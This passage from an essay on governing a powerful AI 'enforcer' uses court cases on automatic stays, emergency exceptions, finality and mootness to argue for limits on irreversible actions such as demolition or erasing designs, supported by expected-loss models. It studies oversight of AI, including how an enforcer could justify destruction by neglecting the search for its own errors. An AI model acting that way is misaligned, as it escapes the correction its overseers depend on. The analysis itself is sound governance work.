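| Collective expulsion | Yes |
| Harm to private or family life | No, but an independent authority must examine the claim properly |

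De Souza Ribeiro's claim was of the last kind, but he still won unanimously. The judges thought 49 minutes was too short for any serious examination of his case. The urgent-applications judge could only declare that the request no longer had a purpose.

A scholarly *Case Note* on the judgment interprets it as drawing the line at "irreversible damage". That is roughly right, but the court sorts cases by the right at stake, not by how long the harm would last. Charities told the judges that officials had separated parents in French Guiana from their children, who then went into the care of strangers. Some of those separations may have done permanent damage, but they would still fall in the last row. Fixed categories are useful because an official can apply them in minutes. A mandate for an AI enforcer could use them too, requiring an automatic stay for every demolition, erasure of designs or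 relocation of a community. The list would cover some actions that turn out to be easy to undo, but the enforcer couldn't argue for exceptions case by case.

Judge Zdravka Kalaydjieva agreed with the result but doubted that it would change much. Officials had been free to deport De Souza Ribeiro within an hour of his application, and she saw no reason to think they would have waited if he had feared torture. She thought the same thing could happen again unless officials were legally required to wait until the courts had had a reasonable chance to consider a stay. This seems right, so even a system that decides stays case by case needs a short automatic stay at the start, or the enforcer can act while the tribunal is still reading the request.

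### Germany's default rule

Germany applies the automatic stay to government orders in general. Section 80 of its Code of Administrative Court Procedure, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *VwGO* (2026), gives suspensive effect to an objection against an official order and to a lawsuit to annul one. The person who objects doesn't have to show a good chance of winning. The exceptions are:

- demands for taxes, public charges and costs;
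- police orders and measures that cannot wait;
- cases that a statute lists, such as challenges by third parties to decisions about investments, jobs, federal transport routes or mobile networks;
- cases in which the authority itself orders immediate execution, because the public interest or someone's overriding private interest requires it.

The exception for taxes makes sense if irreversibility is what matters, since a government can refund money. The last exception could leave the rule with little effect, because the authority that wants to act also decides whether it may act at once. But the authority must explain in writing why the order can't wait, and a court can restore the stay on request. In urgent cases, a single judge can decide. If officials have already carried out the order, the court can tell them to undo it, but that doesn't help someone whose building has already been demolished.

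An official does not have to give the written explanation for an emergency measure against a threat to life, health or property, provided that the official labels it an emergency measure. This waiver is reasonable for a person facing a fire, but an AI enforcer could write out its reasons in seconds, so a mandate modelled on the German code could leave the waiver out.

If the first court dismisses the lawsuit, the German stay normally ends three months after the deadline for submitting the grounds for the next appeal, unless the higher court extends it. Someone with a hopeless case can therefore delay enforcement for a while, but not through every level of appeal.

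Under another section, judges weighing the consequences of a stay on certain large projects should, as a rule, limit it to the steps that would cause irreversible harm. For example, a judge might let surveyors measure the route of a new railway but stop the builders from felling an old wood. At the plant, such a stay would block the demolition but allow inspections, guards and a seal, so the enforcer could keep containing the danger during the appeal.

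### India's directions on demolition

Officials in several Indian states had been demolishing the homes of people accused of crimes, sometimes within days of the accusation. The states replied that the buildings broke municipal rules. Raghuwanshi (2025), in *When Bulldozer Justice Breeds Injustice*, puts the number of people who lost their homes to punitive and arbitrary demolition in 2022 and 2023 at around 740,000, though a figure that large probably includes many clearances that had nothing to do with a criminal case. In September 2024 India's Supreme Court stopped demolitions across the country unless it gave permission, with a few exceptions. On 13 November, in the Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2024), it replaced that order with a procedure for every authority to follow:

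1. The authority sends the owner or occupier a notice by registered post and fixes a copy to the building. The notice describes the violation, lists the documents the owner should bring and gives the date of a hearing. The owner has at least 15 days to respond. The authority also emails the district's chief official, whose office sends an automatic acknowledgement, so that nobody can backdate the notice.
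2. The authority hears the owner in person and keeps minutes.
3. It issues a written order that answers the owner's arguments. The order must say whether the owner could legalise the building by paying a fee, whether only part of it is illegal, and why demolition is the only option.
4. Nobody carries out the order for 15 days after the owner receives it, even if the law provides no appeal. The owner can use the time to go to court or to remove the illegal part.
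5. If no court or appeal body has stayed the order by then, officials inspect the building, write a report that two witnesses sign, and film the demolition.

Officials who break these rules face contempt proceedings and prosecution. They must also restore the property at their own expense and pay damages.

The third step is close to the rule of the least irreversible measure. The fourth is weaker than a German stay. One of the lawyers in the case, M.R. Shamshad, had proposed barring demolition until the owner's appeal was over, but the directions give only 15 days, after which the owner needs a judge to grant a stay. The plant's owners, whose appeal takes 30 days, would be unprotected for the last 15. But the fixed period does give them time to ask for a stay, which De Souza Ribeiro never had. The judges remarked that "Heavens would not fall" if officials waited a little, and the wait also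 gives people who don't appeal time to pack and find somewhere else to live.

The directions don't apply to unauthorised structures on roads, footpaths, railway land or riverbanks, or to demolitions that a court has ordered. The first exclusion may be large in practice, since people with nowhere else to live often build in such places.

The judges also said that if officials suddenly single out one building soon after the police accuse an occupant of a crime, and leave similar buildings nearby alone, a court may presume that they are using a pretext to punish the occupant. The officials then have to prove otherwise. A tribunal could apply the same presumption to an AI enforcer. If the enforcer demolished one plant over its shipping records and ignored ten others with similar records, it would have to explain the difference.

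The Supreme Court of India compared demolition with the death penalty. In death penalty cases, Indian law goes further than an automatic stay. The state may not execute a prisoner until the High Court has confirmed the trial court's sentence, even if the prisoner doesn't appeal. Compulsory confirmation would suit the valley, because an automatic stay that begins with an appeal doesn't help people who are too frightened or scattered to file one.

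Raghuwanshi reports that in March 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the state of Uttar Pradesh to pay one million rupees to each of several homeowners whose houses the state had demolished without due process, a sign of how seriously the court takes the matter. The demolitions dated from 2021, so the order shows that a government can be made to pay compensation for skipping the procedure, but not whether officials now skip it less often.

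Personal liability probably gives the directions much of their force, but it is the part that is hardest to apply to an AI. An official who may have to pay for rebuilding a house out of their own salary has a strong reason to check the file again, and an AI enforcer has no salary to lose. Its designers can train it to treat wrongful destruction as a serious failure, or the people who run it can be made to pay, but an official's fear of financial ruin doesn't depend on anyone getting the training right.

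### Spoiled poultry and demolished houses

In October 1906 health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad, from a cold-storage warehouse in Chicago. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food at once. The company refused, saying the poultry was wholesome and would keep for another three months, which was plenty of time for a hearing. The inspectors then shut down the entire business until the company gave in.

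The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). Justice Rufus Peckham wrote that the city could destroy unfit food first and hold the hearing afterwards. The owner could sue, and the officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been bad, because their own finding would not bind anyone. Peckham thought this gave the owner ample protection. The company's lawyers had pointed out that once the inspectors destroyed the poultry, the owner would have nothing left to show the jury. Keeping one bird from each barrel as evidence would have met much of this objection.

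Peckham objected that somebody would have to guard the barrels during the three months, which would cost money and might not work. This is hard to accept, because while the dispute went on the inspectors were letting nothing in or out of a warehouse that usually held about two million dollars' worth of goods. They were evidently able to keep 47 barrels where they were. Peckham called the closure of the whole business "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but that criticism wouldn't have applied to sealing only the barrels. He also left it largely to the legislature to decide what counts as an emergency, so the owner couldn't argue in court that there wasn't one.

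Israel's Supreme Court took a narrower view in a case about house demolitions. Regulation 119, which dates from British rule in Palestine, allows a military commander to demolish or seal a house in response to certain violent offences. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the court to give residents of the West Bank and Gaza a chance to object first, and then at least 48 hours to petition the court. The state said it usually allowed this already, but had to demolish promptly in the gravest cases to deter others.

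In *Association for Civil Rights v. Central District Commander* (HCJ 358/88, 1989), the High Court of Justice ruled for the association and held that a demolition order must include notice that the people affected can choose a lawyer and put their case to the commander by a set date. They must then be given more time to go to court. The exception is for continuing military operations, such as when soldiers responding to an attack have to clear an obstacle. In other urgent cases, the army may seal the house on the spot and hold the hearing later, because sealing "is not irreversible".

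The state's deterrence argument therefore failed as a reason to skip the hearing. A demolition could not prevent an attack that had already happened. A quick demolition might deter the next attacker better than a slow one, but the association replied that nobody had shown this, and that a commander who acts immediately after an atrocity may be acting on public anger before the facts are clear. The ruling concerned only the procedure and left the power to demolish houses in place.

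### A test for emergencies

These cases suggest a test. An AI enforcer may take an irreversible action before a hearing only if

1. the harm it fears will come before any hearing could take place,
2. that harm is itself irreversible, and
3. no reversible measure will hold the harm off until the hearing.

The Israeli exception meets the test when soldiers are under fire and an obstacle is in their way. Demolishing a house to deter future attackers fails the first condition. Destroying the Chicago poultry meets the second condition, since bad meat can kill people. But it fails the first, because the company was willing to wait for a hearing, and the third, because a padlock would have kept the barrels off the market. The draft treaty on superintelligence lets states skip milder steps in an emergency, and they could use a test like this to decide when they are in one.

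The first condition depends on how fast the tribunal is. In the earlier example of an unsealed plant, each day of waiting added an expected loss of 3 units. A two-day hearing would add 6, less than the expected loss of 10 from destroying the plant today. If two days are enough to expose most of the enforcer's mistakes, this plant isn't an emergency even without a seal. A tribunal that sits at night and on holidays, as the Conseil d'État could, leaves fewer cases in which the enforcer can say there was no time.

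AI judges might be able to decide a case in a minute, but the owners still need time to learn of the accusation, find their records and answer. A hearing held before they can do so is hardly better than the 49 minutes in French Guiana.

The enforcer has to apply the test first, because by assumption nobody else has time. It should file its evidence for each condition with the tribunal before it acts. If the owners appeal afterwards, the enforcer should have to prove its case, as the inspectors in Chicago would have had to. I would also have the tribunal rule separately on whether there was an emergency and whether the plant was guilty. Otherwise, an enforcer that was usually wrong about urgency would seem to be doing well because it was usually right about guilt.

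### Whether a stronger enforcer can afford to wait

A homeowner may shoot an intruder in a situation where a team of trained police officers should arrest him instead. The officers can't plead necessity as easily, because they have gentler options that would work. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI enforcer, so the more capable it is, the harder it should be for it to plead necessity.

The rule of the least irreversible measure, with its limit *L* on risk, makes the argument fairly precise. If a stronger enforcer can do everything a weaker one can and more, it has a larger set of options, so its best option is at least as good. An enforcer that can surround the plant with a hundred tireless machines can't argue, as Chicago could, that guards are expensive and might fail.

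Speed helps as well. If a release becomes unstoppable at noon on Friday and an army needs three days to destroy the plant, the army has to begin on Tuesday. An enforcer that needs ten minutes can wait until 11:50 on Friday, and the hearing can use the three days in between. (This works only if it knows about noon on Friday. An enforcer that is unsure of the deadline has to leave a margin.)

One weakness of the argument is that it compares an enforcer with a weaker one facing the same danger, while people who propose AI enforcers expect the dangers to grow too. A community with advanced AI of its own might hide a release mechanism in a sealed plant, or open the seal without setting off an alarm. The relevant measure is the enforcer's strength relative to the people it is trying to contain, and that might not increase at all. Its strength may also be too far away to use in time. Forethought's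 nightwatchmen would be stronger than anyone in their own colony, but help from the next star could take years to arrive.

Still, Forethought and Neyman both want the enforcer to be far stronger than anyone it polices. If it is, most of its pleas of necessity against ordinary dangers should fail. Neyman's night watchman, for example, could stop an invading army without injuring anyone, so it should also be able to keep a vaccine plant closed for a month.

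### Dangers that leave no margin

The best reply is that for some dangers even a tiny chance of failure is intolerable, and no amount of strength brings the chance to zero. Suppose that a release would do 2 billion units of harm instead of 2,000. Sealing the plant still costs 5 units, and the seal fails to contain a guilty plant with probability *s*. If the enforcer's probability of guilt is *p*, the expected loss is 5 + 2,000,000,000*ps* from sealing and 100(1 − *p*) from demolition, assuming that demolition itself never causes a release. Demolition has the lower expected loss when *p* is above

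95 / (100 + 2,000,000,000*s*).

| Chance that the seal fails | Suspicion above which demolition has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 21,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 4.5% |
| 1 in a billion | About 93% |

With the seal from the earlier examples (the first row), the enforcer would demolish plants on almost no evidence. Near the threshold, it would destroy about 21,000 innocent plants for every guilty one. Each of those demolitions could satisfy the three-part test if *L* is small enough, because no available seal would keep the danger within the limit. So the reply succeeds given its assumptions, and if the danger is real, it might be right to accept that many wrongful demolitions.

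But the table also shows that the threshold depends heavily on the quality of the seal, which a strong enforcer can improve. If the seal fails once in a billion times, the threshold returns to the 93 percent of the original example, even though the harm is a million times greater. Three independent barriers that each fail once in a thousand times would be enough. It is hard to know that they are independent, though, since one software bug could open all three. Testing can't confirm the failure rate either, because an engineer would need around three billion trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it is below one in a billion.

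The calculation also treated demolition as perfectly safe, although a crew can spill the pathogen and operators may release it before the crew arrives. If demolition causes a release from a guilty plant once in a million times, and the seal also fails once in a million times, the two risks cancel out, and sealing is better at any suspicion below 95 percent. For the worst dangers, an enforcer that wants to destroy something has to show that destruction is the safer measure, not only that it is permanent.

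Destruction will sometimes be safer than guarding, and premise 2 is true of those cases. If a few grams of a self-spreading pathogen could kill everyone, sterilising the tanks in place is probably better than guarding them, and keeping a sample for the tribunal may be too dangerous. An automatic stay would be a mistake there, and a stay that depends on the tribunal's judgment would come too late.

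The owners could still have a hearing if it came earlier. A community that wants to work with materials in this class could register its plant before it opens, let the tribunal's inspectors examine it, and keep the plant's shipping records where the tribunal can read them. The enforcer would then have to check its suspicion against that file before sterilising anything. For a plant that really made vaccines, a check of a few seconds might reveal that the shipping record had been misread.

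## When a decision becomes final

A stay protects the plant only until the tribunal rules. A real tribunal will sometimes find an innocent community guilty, though the argument so far has assumed that it never errs. The evidence that would clear the community may turn up a year later, when the community may have no right to present it or the plant may already be gone.

A decision is *final* once nobody can challenge it any longer. Finality depends on a rule that its makers can change, whereas irreversibility is a fact about the world that no law can change. Either can exist without the other. If the owners miss the deadline for appealing against a seal, the decision to seal is final, even though anyone with the key could easily remove the seal. Conversely, Walter LaGrand's case stayed open at the International Court of Justice for two years after Arizona had executed him.

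Lawyers use "final" in several senses. The legal scholar Aaron-Andrew Bruhl suggests that litigation never ends absolutely, and calls a case final once the ordinary appeals have ended. That sense is the relevant one here because an AI enforcer would probably act at that point. If it is instructed to demolish a building once a decision is final, the deadline for filing an appeal also determines when a mistake becomes permanent.

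### Deadlines and the bar on arguing a case twice

Appeal deadlines can be harsh. In a North Carolina death penalty case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided as part of *Brown v. Allen* (1953), the prisoners' lawyers filed the state appeal one day late. The state courts would not hear it, and the Supreme Court held that the federal courts could not hear the prisoners' claims either.

Courts also refuse to hear a case they have already decided, a rule called *res judicata*, Latin for "a matter decided". Justice Robert Jackson explained in *Brown* that a judgment usually binds the parties even if someone discovers new facts, unless a rule allows a new trial. Habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners ask a court to decide whether their detention is lawful, is less strict, because a prisoner can apply again with new evidence or after a change in the law. But Jackson thought no court should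 have to hear "exactly the same question on the same evidence" again and again.

There is often a deadline for presenting new evidence. According to a survey of state rules in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), 17 states required people to ask for a new trial within 60 days of the judgment, and only nine had no time limit. Such deadlines can pass before an error comes to light. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes that American appeals mostly deal with procedural mistakes and rarely clear anyone. Exonerations typically come after the appeals have ended.

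### Bator's case for finality

In 1963 the legal scholar Paul Bator published "Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners". *Preclusion and Criminal Judgment* (2016) describes it as the academic work most associated with limits on habeas corpus.

1. No procedure guarantees the truth. Any court can be wrong, including a court that reviews another.
2. The possibility of a mistake is therefore not enough reason to look again, because it would justify another look after every look.
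3. Endless review wastes effort, and judges take less care if someone else will decide the case again.
4. People need to settle. Prisoners, victims and the public all have to be able to treat the matter as over.

Therefore, once a court has given a claim a "full and fair" hearing, its decision should stand.

Jackson had made a similar point about error ten years earlier. He wrote that whenever one court reviews another's decisions, it reverses some of them, partly because the judges differ in outlook. A "super-Supreme Court" would therefore reverse many of the Supreme Court's reversals. He concluded that the justices were "infallible only because we are final", and that infallibility was not the reason they had the last word.

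The line sounds like an attack on finality, but Jackson wanted more of it. If later judges are no more likely to be right, they have little reason to overrule earlier ones. Still, the remark also takes away a reason for confidence. A final ruling lets the enforcer demolish the plant, but it adds no evidence that the plant was guilty. An enforcer that raised its probability of guilt from 0.9 to 1 on the day the deadline passed would be making a mistake. (The owners' silence is some evidence against them, but people also miss deadlines because they are frightened or broke.)

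Step 2 holds unless the second review has new evidence. Another panel that reads the same shipping record may simply disagree with the first, but new evidence can show that the first decision was wrong. Of 142 people sentenced to death by American courts since 1973 and later cleared, 18 were cleared by DNA tests done after their convictions.

Review may also cost less than Bator thought. *Beyond Finality* (Kim 2013) argues that more generous review often saves the state money. A tribunal with AI help could reread a file very cheaply, although witnesses' time would cost as much as before. The worry that repeated review makes judges careless is harder to dismiss. The chief justices of the American states warned in 1952 that repeated federal hearings would lead to "dilution of the judicial sense of responsibility". An AI judge might not become careless in this way, but the humans who supervise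 it could.

People in the valley need a final decision, because a family has to know whether to plant an orchard and others will rely on whatever the tribunal decides. But finality gives no peace to an innocent prisoner. The year Bator's article appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Fay v. Noia* that ordinary ideas of finality must give way when prisoners claim that a state has violated their constitutional right to liberty.

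Bator was mostly concerned with people in prison. If a court refuses to reopen a prisoner's case, a governor can still grant a pardon. Nobody can do anything comparable once the enforcer has demolished the plant. Bator's premises may justify ending the argument about the plant at some point, but they don't show that anyone should knock it down on the day the argument ends.

### A late claim of innocence

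In September 1981, someone fatally shot two police officers near Los Fresnos, Texas. A jury convicted Leonel Herrera of one of the murders, and he pleaded guilty to the other. The prosecution had two eyewitness identifications, blood on Herrera's jeans that matched one victim's type, and a letter in which he came close to confessing. More than eight years after the trial, he produced sworn statements that the killer was his brother Raul, who had died in 1984. Texas gave defendants only 30 days to request a new trial based on new evidence, so Herrera turned to the federal courts.

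Six of the nine justices ruled against him. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that federal courts review whether a state trial was constitutional, not whether the verdict was correct. He added that a retrial after ten years might be less accurate than the first trial, because witnesses forget and die. Rehnquist assumed, for the sake of argument, that a "truly persuasive" showing of innocence would make an execution unconstitutional. But the bar would have to be "extraordinarily high", and the statements Herrera submitted, which were inconsistent about how many people were in the killer's car, fell far short of it. Prisoners with late evidence could ask for clemency, which had provided the remedy in 47 of the 65 wrongful convictions in one classic collection.

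Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that clemency is an act of grace and a constitutional right can't depend on one. He also thought Rehnquist's comparison of the two trials was irrelevant. A second trial might well be worse than the first, but the Court still had to decide whether the first verdict, in light of the new evidence, was reliable enough to execute someone. Blackmun would have given relief to any prisoner who could show that he was probably innocent.

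Herrera's side had suggested that a court that found the new evidence good enough should cancel his death sentence but leave him in prison. Rehnquist thought it would be a "rather strange jurisprudence" that spared a man's life because he might be innocent and then kept him locked up until he died. It would be strange if a court had to treat him as either guilty or innocent, but there can be enough doubt about a prisoner's guilt to rule out killing him without there being enough to justify releasing him.

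The plant has two thresholds of this kind. On the earlier figures, keeping it sealed for another 30 days is better than demolishing it if the chance of innocence is above about 7 percent. If reopening a guilty plant leads to a release, reopening is better than demolition only when the chance of innocence is above about 95 percent. Between those figures the plant should stay sealed, so new evidence can be enough to stop the demolition but far from enough to justify reopening.

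Herrera was probably guilty. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that no judge at any level had expressed doubt about his guilt. He was executed in Huntsville in 1993, according to Executed Today, a website about the history of executions. Callahan's *In Limbo* explains that the Supreme Court left open whether innocence alone can entitle a condemned prisoner to relief.

### How long errors take to surface

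*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) estimates how often American courts sentence innocent people to death. The researchers chose death sentences because lawyers and judges recheck them thoroughly enough to find a large share of the errors.

One study covered all 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between January 1973 and December 2004. By the end of that period, states had executed 943 of them, and 117, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that would clear them. Courts or governors had reversed or reduced the sentences of another 2,675, who had left death row but were still in prison. The 1.6 percent figure underestimates the rate of wrongful convictions, because many of the others had arrived on death row recently or had left it before anyone could find an error.

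Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients drop out of a trial, and they deal with it by *survival analysis*. Here exoneration takes the place of a patient's death, and leaving death row for any other reason takes the place of dropping out. Suppose that at time tᵢ there are nᵢ people on death row and dᵢ of them win exoneration. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share who would win it by time t, if everyone stayed on death row, is

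1 − Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product runs over every tᵢ up to t. For example, if 2 of 1,000 prisoners win exoneration in year 5, and 1 of the 400 who remain does so in year 10, the estimate is 1 − 0.998 × 0.9975, or about 0.45 percent. Simply dividing 3 by 1,000 would give 0.3 percent.

The result was 4.1 percent within 21.4 years of conviction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

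The method assumes that people who left death row would otherwise have won exoneration at the same rate as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this. Courts try hard not to execute innocent people and often reduce a sentence when they are unsure, so the executed group probably contains fewer innocent people than average and the resentenced group more. To see how much this could matter, they counted only exonerations that really happened under threat of execution, which gave 2.2 percent by 21.4 years, with 48.3 percent of prisoners resentenced. If none of the executed prisoners would ever have been cleared, and the resentenced ones would have been cleared at 1.77 times the average rate, the total is

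2.2 + 0.483 × 1.77 × 2.2 ≈ 4.1 percent.

Gross and colleagues think the true multiple is about two, so they call their estimate conservative. But nobody has measured the multiple, and if it is one, the total falls to about 3.3 percent. They also had to use exoneration as a stand-in for innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7 percent, while innocent prisoners who are never exonerated would raise it.

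Whatever the exact rate, errors came to light slowly. Among 143 exonerations since 1973, the average time from conviction was 10.1 years and the longest was 33. Executed prisoners had spent an average of 10.7 years on death row. An error that takes the average time to come to light may therefore do so shortly before or after the execution.

People also stop looking for mistakes. Once prisoners no longer faced execution, their exoneration rate dropped to about one eighth of what it had been. In a statement published by the Death Penalty Information Center, Samuel Gross estimated that more than 200 innocent people had been sentenced to death but never cleared, most of them "resentenced to life in prison, and then forgotten".

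A reversible measure may get less scrutiny than an irreversible one. A life sentence leaves far more time to correct a mistake than an execution does, but far fewer people look for mistakes in life-sentence cases. A plant sealed by an AI could be forgotten in the same way, so someone needs to be responsible for checking whether it should stay sealed. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that a case review unit had a part in 4 of 15 known exonerations in the Netherlands.

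### How long to keep a case open

If errors surface slowly, the natural rule is to allow more time for challenges before carrying out actions that are harder to undo. A simple model supports this rule but also shows that it is incomplete.

Suppose the tribunal has ruled against the community in the second case. The machines are off, the designs are in custody, and the enforcer wants to erase them. Let *q* be the chance that the ruling is wrong, and *U* what an innocent community would permanently lose by the erasure. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which hidden errors come to light, and *c* the yearly cost of custody, including the risk of theft. After *t* years, the chance that the ruling is wrong and nobody has noticed is q·e^(−ht). Waiting another year then saves about q·h·U·e^(−ht) and costs *c*. The enforcer should wait until the two are equal, which happens at

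t = (1/h) × ln(qhU/c).

If *qhU* is less than *c* at the start, waiting isn't worthwhile. With *q* at 4 percent and *c* at 0.5 units, the waiting times are as follows.

| Rate at which hidden errors surface | Wait if the loss is 500 units | Wait if the loss is 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 percent a year | None | None |
| 10 percent a year | 14 years | 21 years |
| 50 percent a year | 6 years | 7 years |

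When people are looking, a larger permanent loss justifies a longer wait, as the rule predicts, but doubling the loss at a rate of 10 percent adds only seven years. If the community could replace the designs for 20 units, the enforcer could erase them immediately at any of these rates.

The rule doesn't account for how hard people search for errors. If the yearly rate of finding them falls from 10 percent to 1.25 percent, a drop to one eighth like the one after prisoners leave death row, the best choice under the model is to erase the designs at once. An enforcer could then justify destroying things by not investigating them, so it shouldn't control the budget for the search. Searching harder is usually better. At 10 percent a year, people find about three quarters of the errors before the 14 years of custody are up. At 50 percent, they find 95 percent of them in six years, and the custody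 ends sooner.

The model treats *h* as constant, though Rehnquist was right that memories fade. An enforcer's own logs can stay intact if someone else keeps a copy.

American federal courts once followed the rule. In 1934 the Supreme Court gave convicted people 60 days to seek a new trial on new evidence. In 1938 it let prisoners in death penalty cases apply at any time before the execution. In 1946, after a debate about finality, it set a two-year limit for everyone, including those prisoners. If errors in death penalty cases take ten years on average to discover, the 1938 version was better.

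### Appeals without end

A dangerous community might try to keep appealing forever. Graham Hughes, a law professor at New York University, described a similar worry in a paper for a 1988 colloquium. On one view, prisoners always have an interest in reopening their cases, so only strong curbs will stop them.

Jackson reported that state prisoners filed 127 habeas petitions in federal district courts in 1941 and 541 in 1952, when only 1.8 percent of petitioners succeeded. In the larger states for which he had numbers, repeat petitioners filed between 12 and 25 percent of petitions in the mid-1940s. Jackson feared that judges who have to search a haystack for a needle will decide that the needle isn't worth finding. He also described Adamson, a California prisoner sentenced to death in 1944, who filed a new petition a week before his execution date in 1948 and was still bringing appeals in 1949.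 *Overdue Process*, a paper by the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which campaigns against such delays, describes an execution that a federal judge stayed in September 1988 and that was still on hold more than six years later.

How much a guilty community gains from this depends on what it can do in the meantime. The owners of a sealed plant gain little, because the plant stays shut throughout their appeals.

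But the seal can fail. A 0.1 percent chance of a release every 30 days adds up to about 11 percent over ten years, which no neighbour should have to accept. Once the tribunal has ruled, the enforcer should take the irreversible steps that remove the danger and postpone the others. It can sterilise the tanks, leave samples with the tribunal if that is safe, and lock the building. Owners who later prove their innocence will still have their plant, although their cultures will be gone.

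The objection is stronger in the valley, where people stay in their homes while they appeal, possibly on land they took from their neighbours. A firm deadline makes more sense here, or the neighbours should be able to use part of the land while the appeals continue.

If the enforcer can never reopen a case, a guilty community gets the most complete immunity when the tribunal wrongly clears it. *Adjudication Error, Finality, and Asymmetry in the Criminal Law* argues that both convictions and acquittals should normally be final, with some preference for correcting wrongful convictions. For the plant, correcting a wrongful clearance might have to take priority, since wrongly clearing it could lead to a loss of 2,000 units and wrongly condemning it to a loss of 100. The enforcer, too, should be able to reopen a case with new evidence, but it should start again with a seal and a hearing.

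### One appeal, a deadline or new evidence

Suppose that after one full appeal, covering the facts as well as the law, 40 of every 1,000 rulings against communities are still wrong. Enforcing each one would permanently destroy something worth 500 units. As before, hidden errors surface at 10 percent a year and custody costs 0.5 units a year per case.

| What happens after the full appeal | Wrong rulings found in time | Loss avoided, minus cost of custody |
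|---|---|---|
| The enforcer acts at once | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| Any challenge for two years, then the enforcer acts | About 7 | About 2,600 units |
| Challenges on new evidence only, for 14 years, under a reversible measure | About 30 | About 8,000 units |

Acting straight after the appeal is quick and gives nobody a reason to stall. It is good enough when the loss is small or the enforcer can repair it. With a fixed deadline, everyone knows when the matter will end, but two years is too short for most of these errors, and the tribunal has to hear the same arguments repeatedly until then.

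Reopening a case only for new evidence works better here, because the reason for waiting is that new evidence may still turn up. The tribunal has already heard the old arguments. Jackson objected mainly to prisoners who brought the same case back, so this option would answer most of that objection.

The weak point is deciding what counts as new evidence. A guilty community can produce another witness every year, much as Herrera found four people to blame his dead brother. The tribunal could check each application on paper within a day or so, asking only whether the evidence is really new and whether it might have changed the result. This check can be lenient because passing it only gets the community a hearing, and the designs stay in custody throughout.

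Even so, about ten of the 40 innocent communities would have nothing new to show the tribunal by the end of the 14 years, and the enforcer would erase their designs.

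## When an appeal is moot

An appeal is *moot* when no ruling could give the appellant any relief. If premise 3 is right that a tribunal can give the appellant nothing after an irreversible action, every appeal against such an action becomes moot once the enforcer has acted. Federal courts in the United States must dismiss moot cases, so they have had to develop a test for mootness, which is hard to meet.

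The mootness rule comes from the US Constitution, which allows federal judges to decide only "cases" and "controversies", so they may not answer questions that make no difference to the people in the case. But a case is moot only if it is impossible for the court to grant the winner "any effectual relief whatever", and relief that is partial, small or hard to enforce still counts. An appeal can therefore continue after an irreversible demolition, because a tribunal that can't restore the plant may still be able to order other useful relief.

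Some cases become moot because the appellant already has everything a ruling could give. These cases don't support premise 3, since the appellant loses nothing when the appeal is dismissed.

### A child in Scotland

Jeffrey Chafin, an American soldier, and his British wife, Lynne, had a daughter in 2007. When the army sent him to Afghanistan, Lynne took the girl to Scotland. They joined him in Alabama in February 2010, but the marriage failed and he filed for divorce and custody. A year later the US government deported Lynne for overstaying her visa, and the girl stayed with her father. Lynne then asked a federal court to return their daughter to Scotland under the Hague Convention on child abduction. Under this treaty, a court returns a child to the country where she usually lives, and the courts there decide custody.

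In October 2011 the judge ruled that the girl's home was Scotland. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *International Custody Dispute* (2014), the father asked for a stay within 20 minutes. The judge refused, and mother and daughter left for Scotland the same day. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, dismissed the father's appeal as moot in a single paragraph. It relied on its own 2001 ruling that American courts are powerless once a child has left the country. The trial judge then ordered the father to pay more than $94,000 towards the mother's costs.

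In *Chafin v. Chafin* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously revived his appeal. Lynne had argued that no American court could legally order the girl's return. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this was an argument about whether the father should win, and that the father's claim was not so implausible that a court could ignore it. Lynne had also argued that Scotland would ignore such an order. Roberts answered that American courts still had authority over Lynne and could punish her for disobeying, and that she might simply obey. "No law of physics" prevented the girl from coming back, he wrote. Courts often rule without knowing whether anyone will comply, and a claim for $100 million is not moot just because the defendant is broke. The father also wanted the $94,000 bill canceled, which would have been a partial remedy.

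A late ruling is worth roughly *qv* to an appellant, where *q* is the chance that someone obeys it and *v* is what obedience would be worth to the appellant. An appeal is moot only if *qv* is zero. Suppose going home is worth 60 units to the people of the valley, and there is a one in four chance that the territory holding them will let them leave. An order to return them is then worth 15 units. This makes premise 3 false, but it doesn't refute the weaker premise that a late ruling can give the appellant only a little.

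In custody cases, *q* may be low. In January 2013 an English judge refused to send a child back automatically after an American appeals court overturned the order that had brought the child to England. The judge thought an automatic return would be deeply against the child's interests. A judge has more reason to refuse with each year that the child spends going to school and making friends in the new country.

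### Why a strict mootness test means fewer stays

The Supreme Court also reasoned that if a child's departure ended the appeal, judges would grant more stays to keep appeals from becoming moot. A child would then lose months in which she could have been settling in, even if her father had almost no chance of winning. More losing parents would probably appeal, since an appeal would almost guarantee a delay. At the time, they appealed in about 15 percent of cases. Parents who won would also have a reason to flee before the appeal could start. In *Case Commentary*, a guide for American judges, Garbolino (2016) gives the same reasons for not granting stays routinely.

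The plant example works the same way. On the earlier figures, even a stay with a seal fails if the enforcer reliably rebuilds any plant it wrongly destroys. If demolition made the appeal moot, nobody would order the rebuilding, and the stay would pass. People who want an AI enforcer to act quickly therefore have a reason to let late appeals go ahead.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in an opinion that two colleagues joined, described how England and Wales handle these appeals. A parent needs permission to appeal, and gets it only if the appeal has a real prospect of success or there is another compelling reason to hear it. A court that gives permission normally also grants a stay, and the appeal court aims to decide within six weeks. A tribunal that hears appeals against an AI enforcer could use the same rules. They would screen out many of the hopeless appeals that automatic stays attract,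 but would also turn away some innocent owners who don't yet have their evidence.

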